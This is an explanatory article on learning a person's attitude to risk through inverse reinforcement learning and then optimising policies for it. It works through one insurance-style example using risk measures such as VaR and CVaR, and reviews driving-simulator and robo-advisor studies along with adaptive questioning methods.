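# Learning risk preferences by inverse reinforcement learning and optimising policies for them

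## What does it mean to learn someone's attitude to risk and then optimise for it?

An elicit-then-optimise pipeline infers a person's attitude to risk from their choices, then trains a decision rule to act on that attitude. The first step uses inverse reinforcement learning and the second uses reinforcement learning. A robo-advisor (an automated wealth manager) might work this way when it picks investments for a client, as might a self-driving car that has to match its passenger's idea of careful driving. Attitude to risk is whatever makes two people choose differently when they agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities, and how bad each outcome would be if it were certain.

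Suppose someone must choose between two options whose outcomes are measured as losses, so lower is better, a gain is a negative loss, and the worst outcomes are in the upper tail. Option A loses 2 for certain. Option B loses 15 with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.9. A is like paying an insurance premium, and B is like going without cover. B has the lower average loss, at 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, yet many people would choose A and not feel they had made a mistake.

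### Two kinds of learning

Both kinds of learning describe the world as a Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out as the framework that economists and computer scientists share. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the condition of the market and the client's wealth. The decision-maker takes an action, such as buying a portfolio. The action brings an immediate payoff and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. Rawat and Rust write payoffs as rewards. With the sign flipped they become losses $c(s,a)$, and a policy $\pi$ produces the total loss

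$$L^{\pi} = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks losses that come later. The total is random because the states are. The usual aim is to make its expected value as small as possible.

Someone who knew every probability could compute the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning finds it by trial. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the program keeps an estimate of the total loss that follows each action in each state, and after every try it moves the estimate a little towards what happened. For option B, where nothing follows the choice, the update is

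$$Q(B) \leftarrow Q(B) + \alpha\,[\text{loss} - Q(B)],$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. About nine tries in ten pull the estimate towards 0 and the remaining one pulls it towards 15. If the steps shrink at the right rate, it settles at 1.5, while the estimate for A settles at 2. The program must keep trying the action that currently looks worse, or an unlucky early loss of 15 could put it off B for good. In the end it picks B, and more training will not change that, because the average is the thing it minimises.

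Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, takes a record of what someone did and finds an objective that those actions would serve. It is useful when nobody can write the objective down. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning, learns which actions someone takes in which states without inferring an objective.

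### Ways of scoring a risky loss

A risk objective is any rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number to minimise. The expected value is one such rule, and different rules rank policies A and B differently.

| Risk objective | Option A | Option B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| Mean plus 0.1 × variance | 2 | 3.525 | A |
| Expected squared loss | 4 | 22.5 | A |
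| VaR at 85% | 2 | 0 | B |
| CVaR at 90% | 2 | 15 | A |

The mean-variance objective is $E[L] + \theta\,\mathrm{Var}(L)$, where $\theta$ expresses how much the person dislikes spread. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) write in *Robo-advising* that it is the most popular framework among robo-advising firms. B has a variance of 20.25, so A becomes the better choice once $\theta$ exceeds roughly 0.025. One weakness is that variance penalises outcomes better than the mean as heavily as outcomes worse by the same amount.

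Expected utility theory transforms the losses and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The person minimises $E[d(L)]$, where the disutility function $d$ measures how bad each loss feels. If $d$ curves upwards, large losses feel disproportionately bad and the person is risk averse. With $d(x) = x^k$, the person chooses A for any $k$ above about 1.14. The theory has a long history in economics, but *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) lists reasons to doubt it as a description of people. Experiments since the 1950s have found choices that no disutility function can explain, and Rabin's calibration theorem shows that a little risk aversion over moderate stakes implies an absurd amount over large ones.

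Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. B loses nothing 90% of the time, so its VaR at 85% is 0. It would still be 0 if the bad outcome were 15,000 instead of 15.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, looks into the part of the distribution that VaR ignores. At level 90% it is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, which for B is 15. Some authors label it by the size of the tail, so that the same quantity appears as CVaR at 0.1. The definition needs care when losses come in lumps. A common formula takes the average of all losses at or above the VaR, and Singh and colleagues restrict it to continuous distributions for good reason: B's VaR at 90% is 0, every outcome of B is at or above 0, and the formula would return 1.5. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting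 Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, use a version that works for any distribution with a finite mean:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L) = \min_{r}\Big\{ r + \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big[\max(L-r,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For B at 90%, any $r$ between 0 and 15 gives $r + 10 \times 0.1 \times (15 - r) = 15$.

CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, the class that Singh and colleagues use to model people. Among other conditions, coherence requires that the score for two combined risks never exceed the sum of their separate scores. VaR can break this rule. Two independent copies of B each have a VaR of 0 at 85%, but the chance that neither makes a loss is only 0.81, so the VaR of the pair is 15.

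### The distortion riskmetric

Most of these objectives belong to one family. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their pipeline on it, and it allows one mathematical object to stand for a person's attitude. The object is a distortion function $h$, defined on the interval from 0 to 1, with $h(0) = 0$ and a finite total amount of rise and fall. The distortion riskmetric that it defines is

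$$\rho_h(L) = \int_0^1 q_L(1-u)\,\mathrm{d}h(u),$$

where $q_L(t)$ is the loss quantile at $t$, which is the VaR at that level. The variable $u$ counts down from the worst case: near $u = 0$ the quantile is the largest loss, and near $u = 1$ the smallest. The rise of $h$ at each point is the weight that the corresponding loss receives. Where expected utility bends losses, a distortion function bends probabilities.

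For B, the quantile $q_B(1-u)$ equals 15 while $u$ is below 0.1 and 0 after that, so the integral reduces to $15 \times h(0.1)$. (If $h$ jumps exactly at 0.1, the definition of the quantile has to match the side on which it jumps.) *Systemic Risk* (2019) gives the distortion functions for the two tail measures. For CVaR at 90%, $h(u) = \min(1, u/0.1)$, so $h(0.1) = 1$ and B scores 15. For VaR at 85%, $h(u)$ is 0 up to $u = 0.15$ and 1 beyond it, so $h(0.1) = 0$ and B scores 0. For the plain mean, $h(u) = u$, so B scores 1.5. Range value at risk, which *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) also covers, averages the quantiles between two levels and drops the extreme tail. Between 85% and 95%, B scores 7.5.

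*Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics* (2023) treats a person as risk averse when $h$ is concave, meaning that it rises fastest near $u = 0$, where the worst losses sit. CVaR's $h$ is concave, but VaR's is not because it jumps suddenly. The value of $h(1)$ determines how certain losses are scored. If $h(1) = 1$, adding a certain loss of 5 raises the score by 5. The inter-quantile range, the gap between a high quantile and the matching low one, has $h(1) = 0$, so every certain loss scores zero. *Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2025) therefore places it outside the narrower class of distortion risk measures, in which $h$ never falls and ends at 1. A person who only wanted to minimise the inter-quantile range at 95% would accept a certain loss of 2,000 to avoid B. It is hard to believe that anyone's whole objective is to minimise this range,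 but doing so makes some sense for an investor comparing portfolios with similar averages.

### What a learner that ignores risk gets wrong

Suppose a person minimises CVaR at 90% and chooses A. Cheng and colleagues and several others observe that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes people care only about expected loss. A program built on that assumption can't explain the choice of A by the person's aversion to risk. If it takes the losses as given, it treats A as a mistake that raises the person's expected loss by 0.5, and it recommends B next time.

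If instead the program is free to infer how bad each outcome is for the person, it can explain the choice perfectly and still be wrong. A is the better option on average only if $0.1 \times c(15)$ exceeds $c(2)$. With $c(2)$ fixed at 2, the program infers that $c(15)$ is more than 20. Suppose the next choice is between one certain loss of 15 and ten certain losses of 2 in a row. The program values the ten small losses at 20 in total and the single large one at more than 20, so it recommends losing 20, although the person would rather lose 15. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove the general point that in a world without chance, a risk attitude of the expected-utility kind has no effect on which policies are best. The program attributes the original choice to a dislike of one particular outcome, when the person actually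 disliked the uncertainty. That choice fits both explanations, so it can't reveal the error.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same limitation in learning from data. Methods that match only expected returns cannot separate two distributions with equal means, whatever their variance or tails. Such a method cannot distinguish B from a certain loss of 1.5. Lazzati and Metelli address this by representing the task with a reward function and the risk attitude with a separate utility function. In a small test, they asked 15 people what they would do at each point of a five-step problem with money at stake. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected, which existing models of inverse reinforcement learning did not allow for.

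### The two stages

In the first stage of Liu and colleagues' pipeline, the person repeatedly chooses between two loss distributions, such as two portfolios. The program uses these answers, which may contain mistakes, to select one distortion function from a finite set of candidates. The second stage takes that function as given and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that makes the corresponding riskmetric of the total loss small. Liu and colleagues apply the riskmetric once, to the total loss (static risk). Other systems measure risk again at every step (nested risk), which can lead to a different policy. Some designs mix the two stages. For example, Alsabah and colleagues' robo-advisor decides in each period whether to invest using its current estimate of the client's risk preferences or to ask the client to choose a portfolio, which takes the client's time.

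The true objective is the one the person holds, and the elicited objective is the one the first stage produces. The two can differ. If the true objective is CVaR at 90% but the first stage produces VaR at 85%, the second stage will choose B, even if it optimises perfectly. B's CVaR at 90% is 15, while A's is 2. True-objective regret is how much worse a policy does, by the true objective, than the best policy available, so B's regret is 13.

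### Asking, copying and inferring

The simplest alternative is to ask people, as robo-advisors already do with online questionnaires about how a client would react to a fall in the market. Alsabah and colleagues cite several reasons to distrust the answers. People claim to tolerate more risk in hypothetical situations than they do in real ones, and when Yook and Everett gave the same investors six standard questionnaires, the results correlated poorly. Asking for a number is no easier. Few people could say whether their own $\theta$ is above or below 0.025, because they would have to understand what the number means within a particular objective, as Wang and Wong (2026) point out in *PreFER*.

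Choices do not necessarily reveal someone's attitude to risk any better than self-reports do. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from more than 579,000 respondents. They estimated each measure's reliability as the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Self-reported willingness to take risks reached 0.61, while behavioural tasks reached only 0.25, or 0.33 for tasks about investment. The average correlation between one measure and another was 0.17. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students four common choice tasks with real money, and the preferences they revealed were stable in fewer than half of the pairwise comparisons between tasks. The students' ratings of how risky their choices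 were varied with the estimates, so they seem to have known that they were taking more risk in one task than in another. If so, the objective depends partly on how the question is asked, and a pipeline may be designed to recover a single true objective that the person does not have.

The better argument for inferring risk preferences is that the second stage needs a precise objective to optimise. A client who reports being "fairly willing to take risks" has given a stable answer, but a program cannot use it to decide whether to minimise VaR at 85% or CVaR at 90%. Choices between loss distributions give direct evidence about which to minimise. Because such choices have low reliability, a pipeline needs many of them, along with a choice model, which is an assumption about how often and when people pick the option that is worse by their own objective.

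A system can copy a person's actions without learning their objective, but the copied policy can fail when circumstances change. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise, can make a learned policy useless while the objective behind it still applies. Suppose the chance of losing 15 under option B drops from 0.1 to 0.01. A system that has copied "take A" keeps paying 2. But for a person who minimises CVaR at 90%, B is now the better option, because its loss averages only 1.5 over the worst tenth of cases.

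How far an inferred objective carries over to new environments is less certain than this suggests. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that behaviour in one fixed environment identifies a reward only partly, and that the reward transfers only to environments that are similar enough in the relevant respects. Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for risk attitudes: two utility functions can both explain everything a person does in one environment yet share no optimal policy in another. In the example, among distortion functions with $h(1) = 1$, choosing A over the original B establishes only that $h(0.1)$ is greater than 2/15. The new choice depends on $h(0.01)$, which the old choice barely constrains. A system that has observed only the first choice cannot distinguish a person who uses CVaR at 90% from one who uses CVaR at 99%, because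 both choose A. In the second choice, only the 99% person still chooses A, because CVaR at 99% still scores B at 15.

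## What can be inferred about risk preferences from watching someone act?

A single choice of A over B leaves most of a person's distortion function undetermined. But people make many risky choices when they drive, travel or invest, and several research groups have tried to infer risk attitudes from that behaviour without asking any questions. Their methods differ mainly in what the researchers assume they already know, such as the costs the person is trying to avoid.

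### A worst case over a set of probabilities

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, introduced one such method in 2017, and Singh and colleagues later extended it. They assume that a person scores risky losses with a coherent risk measure. Besides the condition on combined risks, coherence requires that a loss which is never larger than another gets no higher score, that a certain extra loss of 5 adds 5 to the score, and that doubling every loss doubles the score. When the number of outcomes is finite, every measure that meets these conditions has the form

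$$\rho(L) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i q_i L_i.$$

The person acts as if they considered a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions, called the risk envelope, worked out the average loss of an action under each, and judged the action by the worst average. The person is risk neutral if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and prepares for the worst outcome, however unlikely, if it contains every possible distribution.

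For option B, which loses 15 with probability 0.1, the envelope is an interval of values for that probability. For the plain mean, the interval is the single point 0.1. CVaR at 90% allows any reweighting that multiplies each probability by at most 10, so its interval runs from 0 to 1 and B scores 15. In general, B scores 15 times the upper end of the interval, which corresponds to $h(0.1)$ for a distortion function.

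The envelope can also represent doubt about the probabilities. Singh and colleagues give Ellsberg's 1961 example, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People who win $10 for a red ball prefer to draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. No single probability of red in the second urn explains both preferences, but a set of probabilities can, because the worst case for a bet on red and the worst case for a bet on black can be different members of the set.

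### How a choice cuts the envelope

Suppose a driver chooses a gap $u$, between 0 and 1, behind another car. If the car in front keeps going, the penalty is $u^2$, because the driver falls behind. If it brakes, the penalty is $(1-u)^2$, because the gap was too small. A driver who assigned a single probability $q$ to braking would face an average penalty of $(1-q)u^2 + q(1-u)^2$, which is smallest at $u = q$.

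Now suppose the driver chooses $u = 0.3$. The program first finds the probabilities for which a slightly larger or smaller gap would not have lowered the average cost. Only $q = 0.3$ qualifies, and under it the chosen gap costs 0.21 on average, so the driver's worst case can't have been higher than 0.21. At this gap the average cost is $0.09 + 0.4q$, which exceeds 0.21 for any $q$ above 0.3, so the program removes those probabilities from the envelope.

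A different situation can raise the lower end of the interval. Suppose the driver incurs an extra cost of 1 whenever the leader keeps going, and chooses a gap of 0.05. The same steps remove everything below 0.05 and leave an interval from 0.05 to 0.3. Someone who minimised the average cost under one fixed probability would have chosen the same gap both times, so the width of the interval is visible in behaviour if the person faces both situations.

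With more outcomes and controls, the program solves one linear program for each choice, which gives a flat cut through the set of all distributions. If the person chooses optimally, the set that remains after the cuts always contains the true envelope. In a simulation with three outcomes, about 20 choices brought the estimate close to the true envelope. Singh and colleagues also prove that, if costs are strictly convex in the action and the demonstrations eventually fill the space of possible states, the remaining set predicts every action correctly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the set itself is right, and parts of the envelope that never determine a choice can't be inferred from behaviour.

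If the costs are unknown too, each choice depends on products of a probability and a cost weight, so the linear program makes its cuts in the space of these products. Summing the products over outcomes gives the cost weights, and summing them over cost features gives the probabilities. This separation is exact only if the products factor into one set of weights and one distribution, which the linear program can't enforce. In a simulated test with 200 choices, the estimated weights still clustered near the true ones.

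### The driving experiments

Both groups tested the method on ten people who followed a simulated car described to them as an "erratic driver". In Majumdar and colleagues' version, participants used a joystick, and the lead car switched at random among five settings every two seconds, slowing sharply with probability 0.025. Participants knew the settings but not the probabilities, and an on-screen timer counted down to each change. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of driving and used it to predict another minute.

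The most cautious participant dropped well back just before each change and closed in again afterwards, which a risk-neutral model almost entirely failed to predict. The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap to the leader better for eight of the ten participants, with errors up to about 30% lower. Averaged over all ten, however, the two models were nearly level, at 5.85 against 5.96 on the researchers' error measure, because of one participant for whom the risk-sensitive model's error was 11.6 and the risk-neutral model's was 5.6. The inferred envelope for that person covered almost every possible distribution, as if they always planned for the worst case. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that more data might have fixed this. They also point out that the program can't restore distributions it has ruled out, so it can't follow a driver whose attitude to risk changes halfway through.

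Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds the leader did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants again knew the manoeuvres but not the probabilities. The model now looked two manoeuvres ahead and used nested risk. Exact cutting was no longer practical, because it would have required knowing the driver's plans for manoeuvres that never happened. Instead, the researchers used maximum likelihood to estimate lower and upper bounds on the probability of each manoeuvre, together with weights on six costs. Their choice model allowed for mistakes by making the probability of a driving trajectory fall exponentially as its risk score rises.

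This time the risk-sensitive model predicted the gap better for all ten participants. Its errors were 2.6% to 22.0% lower, and 10.6% lower on average. Predictions of relative speed improved for nine of the ten, by up to 23.1%. The gains were largest for the most cautious participant, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. When the cars came within four car lengths, the risk-sensitive model correctly gave braking a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model gave more probability to trajectories that closed the gap further. The two models did about equally well for a participant who stayed about three car lengths back.

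The envelope inferred for the cautious driver put the probability of the leader braking between roughly 0.5 and 0.85, when the true figure was 0.3. The driver could have strongly disliked collisions, or could have believed that the leader braked more often than it did. The comparison between models doesn't show which, because the risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, which the participants never learned. A risk-neutral driver who thought the leader braked 60% of the time would also look risk averse in this test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't minimise average cost under the true probabilities, but much weaker evidence that their attitude to risk is the reason. A better comparison would have used a risk-neutral model with probabilities estimated separately for each driver.

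For another participant, the inferred envelope gave a very low probability to the leader braking and a wide range of probabilities to the leader accelerating. Singh and colleagues attribute this driver's early braking to doubt about whether the leader would accelerate. But a driver who thinks the car in front will hardly ever brake has little reason to brake early, so the envelope may reflect something that the six costs left out.

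The method produces a risk objective, and a second stage could minimise the worst case over the same envelope with different costs. But unlike a distortion function, which applies to any distribution of losses, an envelope for four manoeuvres by one car cannot be used to score a portfolio, or a road where a fifth kind of event can happen.

### Choosing what the person has to react to

Many demonstrations are redundant. If the driver in the small example chooses a gap of 0.3 again in the same situation, the program learns nothing new. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by letting the learner influence the next disturbance, as a robot often can through its own actions. For each possible disturbance, the learner samples actions the person might take in response and computes the direction in which each would cut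 the envelope. It then favours disturbances whose cuts would differ in direction from earlier successful cuts.

In simulations with six randomly generated systems, each run 30 times with and without this scheme, the active version converged faster and varied less from run to run. There is much less evidence from people. Chen and colleagues had participants follow a car in a simulator, but the car chose its manoeuvres from a fixed distribution. They checked afterwards whether the active scheme would have favoured the manoeuvres that proved informative. In the example they describe in detail, it would have given the relevant manoeuvre a probability of 0.42, only slightly above the 0.38 for the next most likely one. They did not run a controlled comparison because participants tend to change their driving style between sessions to do better. This is a fair reason, but such changes are also a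 problem for the whole approach, which assumes that there is one fixed envelope to find.

### Gains and losses around a reference point

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take a different starting point. They draw on prospect theory, a description of choice from behavioural economics in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. In terms of losses, with $x$ the amount by which an outcome is worse than the reference point, the felt loss is

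$$d(x) = \begin{cases} k_-\,x^{\zeta_-}, & x \ge 0,\\ -k_+\,(-x)^{\zeta_+}, & x < 0. \end{cases}$$

If $k_-$ is larger than $k_+$, losses weigh more than gains. Experiments on one-off decisions usually find both exponents below 1, which means people are cautious when choosing between possible gains and willing to gamble when choosing between possible losses.

The function enters through the learning rule. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate for B in proportion to the surprise, $\text{loss} - Q(B)$. Ratliff and Mazumdar transform the surprise first:

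$$Q(B) \leftarrow Q(B) + \alpha\, d\big(\text{loss} - Q(B)\big).$$

Suppose both exponents are 1 and bad surprises count twice as much as good ones. Nine tries in ten still lower the estimate towards 0, but the remaining try now raises it with twice the weight. The estimate settles where $0.9\,Q = 0.1 \times 2 \times (15 - Q)$, at about 2.73 instead of 1.5, so the person prefers A. The same preference results whenever the ratio of $k_-$ to $k_+$ is above roughly 1.4. In longer problems the transformation applies at every step, so this is another nested risk objective.

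To infer the parameters, the program starts from a guess and solves the learning problem using those values. It then computes how probable the observed actions would be under a choice model in which better-scoring actions are exponentially more likely. Ratliff and Mazumdar show that the gradient of this fit satisfies an equation much like the one for $Q$, so the program can solve for the gradient, use it to adjust the parameters, and repeat. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so they run it from five random guesses and keep the best result. They also smooth $d$ near the reference point, where the original function can be infinitely steep.

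The first test used a grid world, where a simulated agent moves across squares towards a prize while avoiding a penalty, and each move has a 7% chance of going astray. The researchers gave agents different risk attitudes, recorded 1,000 trajectories from each, and compared the learned policy with the true one. The distance between policies ranges from 0 for identical action probabilities to 1 for no overlap. With the right family of functions, the average distance was at most 0.047, and for the smoothed function it was between 0.010 and 0.013.

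Ratliff and Mazumdar also tested what happens when the fitted function comes from the wrong family. They recorded 10,000 trajectories from a prospect-theory agent and fitted an exponential function, which can't represent both caution about gains and risk-seeking about losses. The average distance rose to 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the right family, but the learned policy still followed the agent's most likely path. The wrong family may therefore be good enough to predict the agent in this grid, but nearly correct behaviour doesn't show that the learned function matches the agent's risk objective.

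The second test modelled a passenger in Washington, D.C., who repeatedly decides whether to take a ride at the current price or wait. The researchers estimated price changes and travel times from real data, but simulated the passengers. Learned policies were again close to the true ones, with average distances of about 0.01 for the prospect-theory functions. In both tests the researchers fixed the reference point, the discount factor and the randomness of choices at their true values. The tests therefore show that the method can recover behaviour when those values are known, but not that it could separate a passenger's loss aversion from impatience. More loss-averse simulated passengers took rides sooner, and an impatient passenger would do the same when a ride is worth more than its price.

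The fitted parameters define a risk objective that a second stage could reuse in another problem, if the payoffs there are known and the same reference point still makes sense.

### Utility over the total outcome

A method that measures risk afresh at each step is poorly suited to modelling people who care about how much they have already won or lost. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble on €150 or nothing. They expect most people would be more willing to gamble if they already had €1,000 in their wallet than if they had nothing. Their model applies a utility function once, to the total return, which makes the risk static, and it allows the best action to depend on the running total. To compute that action, the program adds the running total to the state and solves an ordinary decision problem.

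They take the payoffs as known and look for every utility function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. In the example with losses, if the disutility is fixed at $d(0) = 0$ and $d(15) = 15$, choosing A over B shows only that $d(2)$ is at most 1.5. This doesn't determine what the same person would do if offered a certain loss of 5 or a 0.25 chance of losing 15. The person would take the certain loss if $d(5)$ is below 3.75 and gamble if it is above.

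Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity matters even in the environment where the person acted. Two utility functions can both explain the behaviour while a policy that is optimal for one scores at least 1 below the optimum for the other, on a scale from 0 to the number of steps. The values they assign to a given policy can also differ by at least 1. More data from the same environment would not remove these problems, because they remain even when the person's behaviour there is observed perfectly.

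Several environments help because each adds constraints that the true function must satisfy. If the person chooses between a certain loss of 5 and a chance $p$ of losing 15, for many values of $p$, the value at which they switch gives $d(5) = 15p$ exactly. Repeating this for other certain losses traces out the whole function. Lazzati and Metelli's theorem guarantees a unique answer for problems with at least three states, two actions and two steps, but only if the learner sees all the person's optimal policies under every possible set of payoffs and probabilities. It gives little indication of how many environments would be enough in practice.

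Lazzati and Metelli offer two algorithms for limited data. The first checks a proposed utility function by computing how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible under that function, and accepts it if the total shortfall across environments is small. The second searches for one function with a small shortfall. When they ran the search on the answers of their 15 participants, who had all faced a single environment, it converged fastest with very large steps. They attribute this partly to how many functions fitted the data. The function found can be used as a risk objective in any problem with the same units, but with data from only one environment, it is an arbitrary choice among the many that fit.

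### Matching whole distributions

Wu and colleagues try to learn more from each demonstration by comparing whole distributions of returns instead of averages. They use first-order stochastic dominance, under which one distribution of losses dominates another if its quantile is no higher at any level. Suppose the person accepts a certain loss of 1.5 and the learner's current policy produces B. Ninety per cent of the time the learner loses 1.5 less than the person, so the violation of dominance is $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$, although the averages are equal. The algorithm adjusts its estimate of the payoffs to shrink such violations, retrains the policy and repeats. It treats the payoff for each state and action as random and learns its distribution.

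In distributional inverse reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the risk measure used to train the policy, and the algorithm does not infer the person's attitude to risk. The main experiments usually use CVaR at 95% in terms of losses. The algorithm produces a distribution of payoffs and a policy suited to the chosen measure. A later stage could reuse the payoffs, but it would still need a way to determine how the person weighs them.

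Wu and colleagues briefly describe another approach, by Lazzati and Metelli (2026), which assumes the payoffs are known and trains a policy whose distribution of returns matches the person's. Every distortion riskmetric depends only on the distribution of the total loss, so a policy that matches this distribution perfectly scores the same as the person on all of them, and it can be trained without knowing which one the person holds. But the method produces only a policy, which, like any copied policy, can fail when the odds change.

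### Costs, beliefs, patience and risk

All these methods have to explain behaviour that can have several causes. A dislike of one outcome can look like a dislike of uncertainty. So can a mistaken belief, as the driving experiments show, and so can impatience. Suppose option A's loss of 2 falls due next year while B is settled today. A risk-neutral person whose discount factor is below 0.75 values A's loss at less than 1.5, and chooses A because of the delay. A program that assumes a discount factor of 1 would classify this person as risk averse.

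Each method assumes part of what it would otherwise have to infer. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the payoffs are known and that the person knows the probabilities. Ratliff and Mazumdar's tests fix the discount factor. Singh and colleagues don't separate beliefs from risk attitude in the envelope, which is harmless for predicting the same driver on the same road but matters if a second stage will plan with better information about probabilities than the driver had. If the cautious driver merely overestimated how often the leader brakes, treating the inferred envelope as a preference will preserve a mistake that the driver would want corrected.

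Even if costs, beliefs and discounting are all known, behaviour may contain no information about risk. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal show this for distortion risk measures when there are only two cost levels. Suppose every option leads to either a low cost $c_1$ or a high cost $c_2$, and $p$ is the chance of the high one. Because $h(1) = 1$ in this class, the score is

$$\rho_h = c_1 + (c_2 - c_1)\,h(p).$$

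Since $h$ never falls as $p$ rises, the option with the smallest $p$ is always among the best. Someone who minimises the mean and someone who minimises CVaR at 99% can therefore both choose it every time, and no number of further observations will tell them apart. Some measures produce ties, such as VaR at 85%, which is the same for a 5% and a 10% chance of the high cost, but the option with the smallest $p$ still minimises them.

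A third cost level changes this, because an option can then make the worst outcome less likely but a moderate one more likely. Options A and B involve losses of 0, 2 and 15, so the choice between them reveals something about $h(0.1)$. In the driving game, the cost of falling behind gave participants a similar trade-off. If the only costs had been "collision" and "no collision", every driver with accurate beliefs and a distortion risk measure could have driven the same way. An observer has to wait for informative trade-offs to arise, whereas Cheng and colleagues use a program to construct them and present them to the person as choices.

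## How do adaptive questions identify a risk objective when the answers are noisy?

A program that writes its own questions can ask a person to choose between options that two risk objectives rank differently. Options A and B can distinguish someone who minimises the mean from someone who minimises CVaR at 90%, because B has the lower mean and A has the lower CVaR. If people always chose what their own objective recommends, one answer would show which of the two they use. But people sometimes get tired, don't fully know what they want, or are nearly indifferent, so the program needs a rule for how much to change its estimate after each answer.

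### Regret as a running score

Cheng and colleagues start from a finite candidate set that contains the true objective. Each candidate $\ell$ pairs a cost function with a risk measure $\rho_\ell$ built from CVaRs at different levels. When the person answers question $G$ by choosing $a$, the program computes the regret of that answer under every candidate:

$$\Phi_\ell(a; G) = \rho_\ell(a) - \min_{b}\rho_\ell(b).$$

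The regret is zero if the candidate would have made the same choice, and otherwise it is the extra risk the person took on by that candidate's standard. After $N$ questions, the program gives each candidate a weight

$$Q_N(\ell) \propto \exp\Big(-k\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi_\ell(a_n; G_n)\Big),$$

known as a Gibbs measure, where $k$ is a learning rate. The weights add up to 1, so the program can treat them like probabilities.

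This scheme scales costs from 0 to 1, so the loss of 15 becomes 1 and the loss of 2 becomes 0.133. If the person chooses A, the regret is zero under CVaR at 90% and 0.033 under the mean. With $k = 4$, the value in the main simulations, the odds in favour of CVaR rise by a factor of 1.14. If the person chooses B, the regret under CVaR is 0.867, and the odds in favour of the mean rise by a factor of 32.

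Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two different candidates, some question separates them, provided there are at least three cost levels and the risk measures don't put unlimited weight on the extreme tail. They also prove that with randomly generated questions the weight of the true candidate tends to 1, because it never accumulates regret, while each rival does whenever a question reveals that it is wrong. The August 2023 version gives no convergence rate. Liu and colleagues attribute to the work an inverse-square-root rate, up to logarithmic factors, which presumably comes from a later version and a harder setting. For a finite set of candidates and error-free answers, the law of large numbers already implies that the rivals' weights shrink exponentially.

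To do better than random questions, the program chooses the question with the most distinguishing power. For two candidates, a question's distinguishing power is the regret of the first candidate's best option under the second, multiplied by the regret of the second's best option under the first. For the mean and CVaR at 90%, the question "A or B?" scores $0.5 \times 13 = 6.5$ in the original units. The product is large only if the choice matters under both candidates. The program can maximise this product for the two candidates with the largest weights, or its average over pairs drawn according to the weights.

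In the main simulation, Cheng and colleagues combined three cost functions, four CVaR levels and three ways of mixing CVaR with the mean, which gave 36 candidates. The program chose from 500 questions, each with two options and three possible outcomes, and the researchers ran the experiment 25 times. Random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to bring the weight of the true candidate close to 1. Both designed methods needed far fewer rounds, and the method that compared the two leading candidates was slightly faster. In one run it ended up alternating between the same two questions, because the candidate in second place kept changing.

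A second simulation also had 36 candidates, but the program had to learn the person's discount factor too. The person answered each question by showing a complete policy for an infinite-horizon problem, with policies judged by nested risk. Learning was slower, and averaging over pairs of candidates gave steadier results than comparing the leading candidates, because the true candidate is often not among the leaders early on.

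If the answers contain no errors and only the risk measure is unknown, a single question can be enough to identify it. Cheng and colleagues prove that for $L$ candidate measures there is a question with $L$ options and $2L+1$ possible outcomes in which a different option is best under each candidate. With 19 candidates, a person would have to compare 19 gambles over 39 outcomes. Hardly anyone could do this reliably, and one mistake would lead to the wrong objective.

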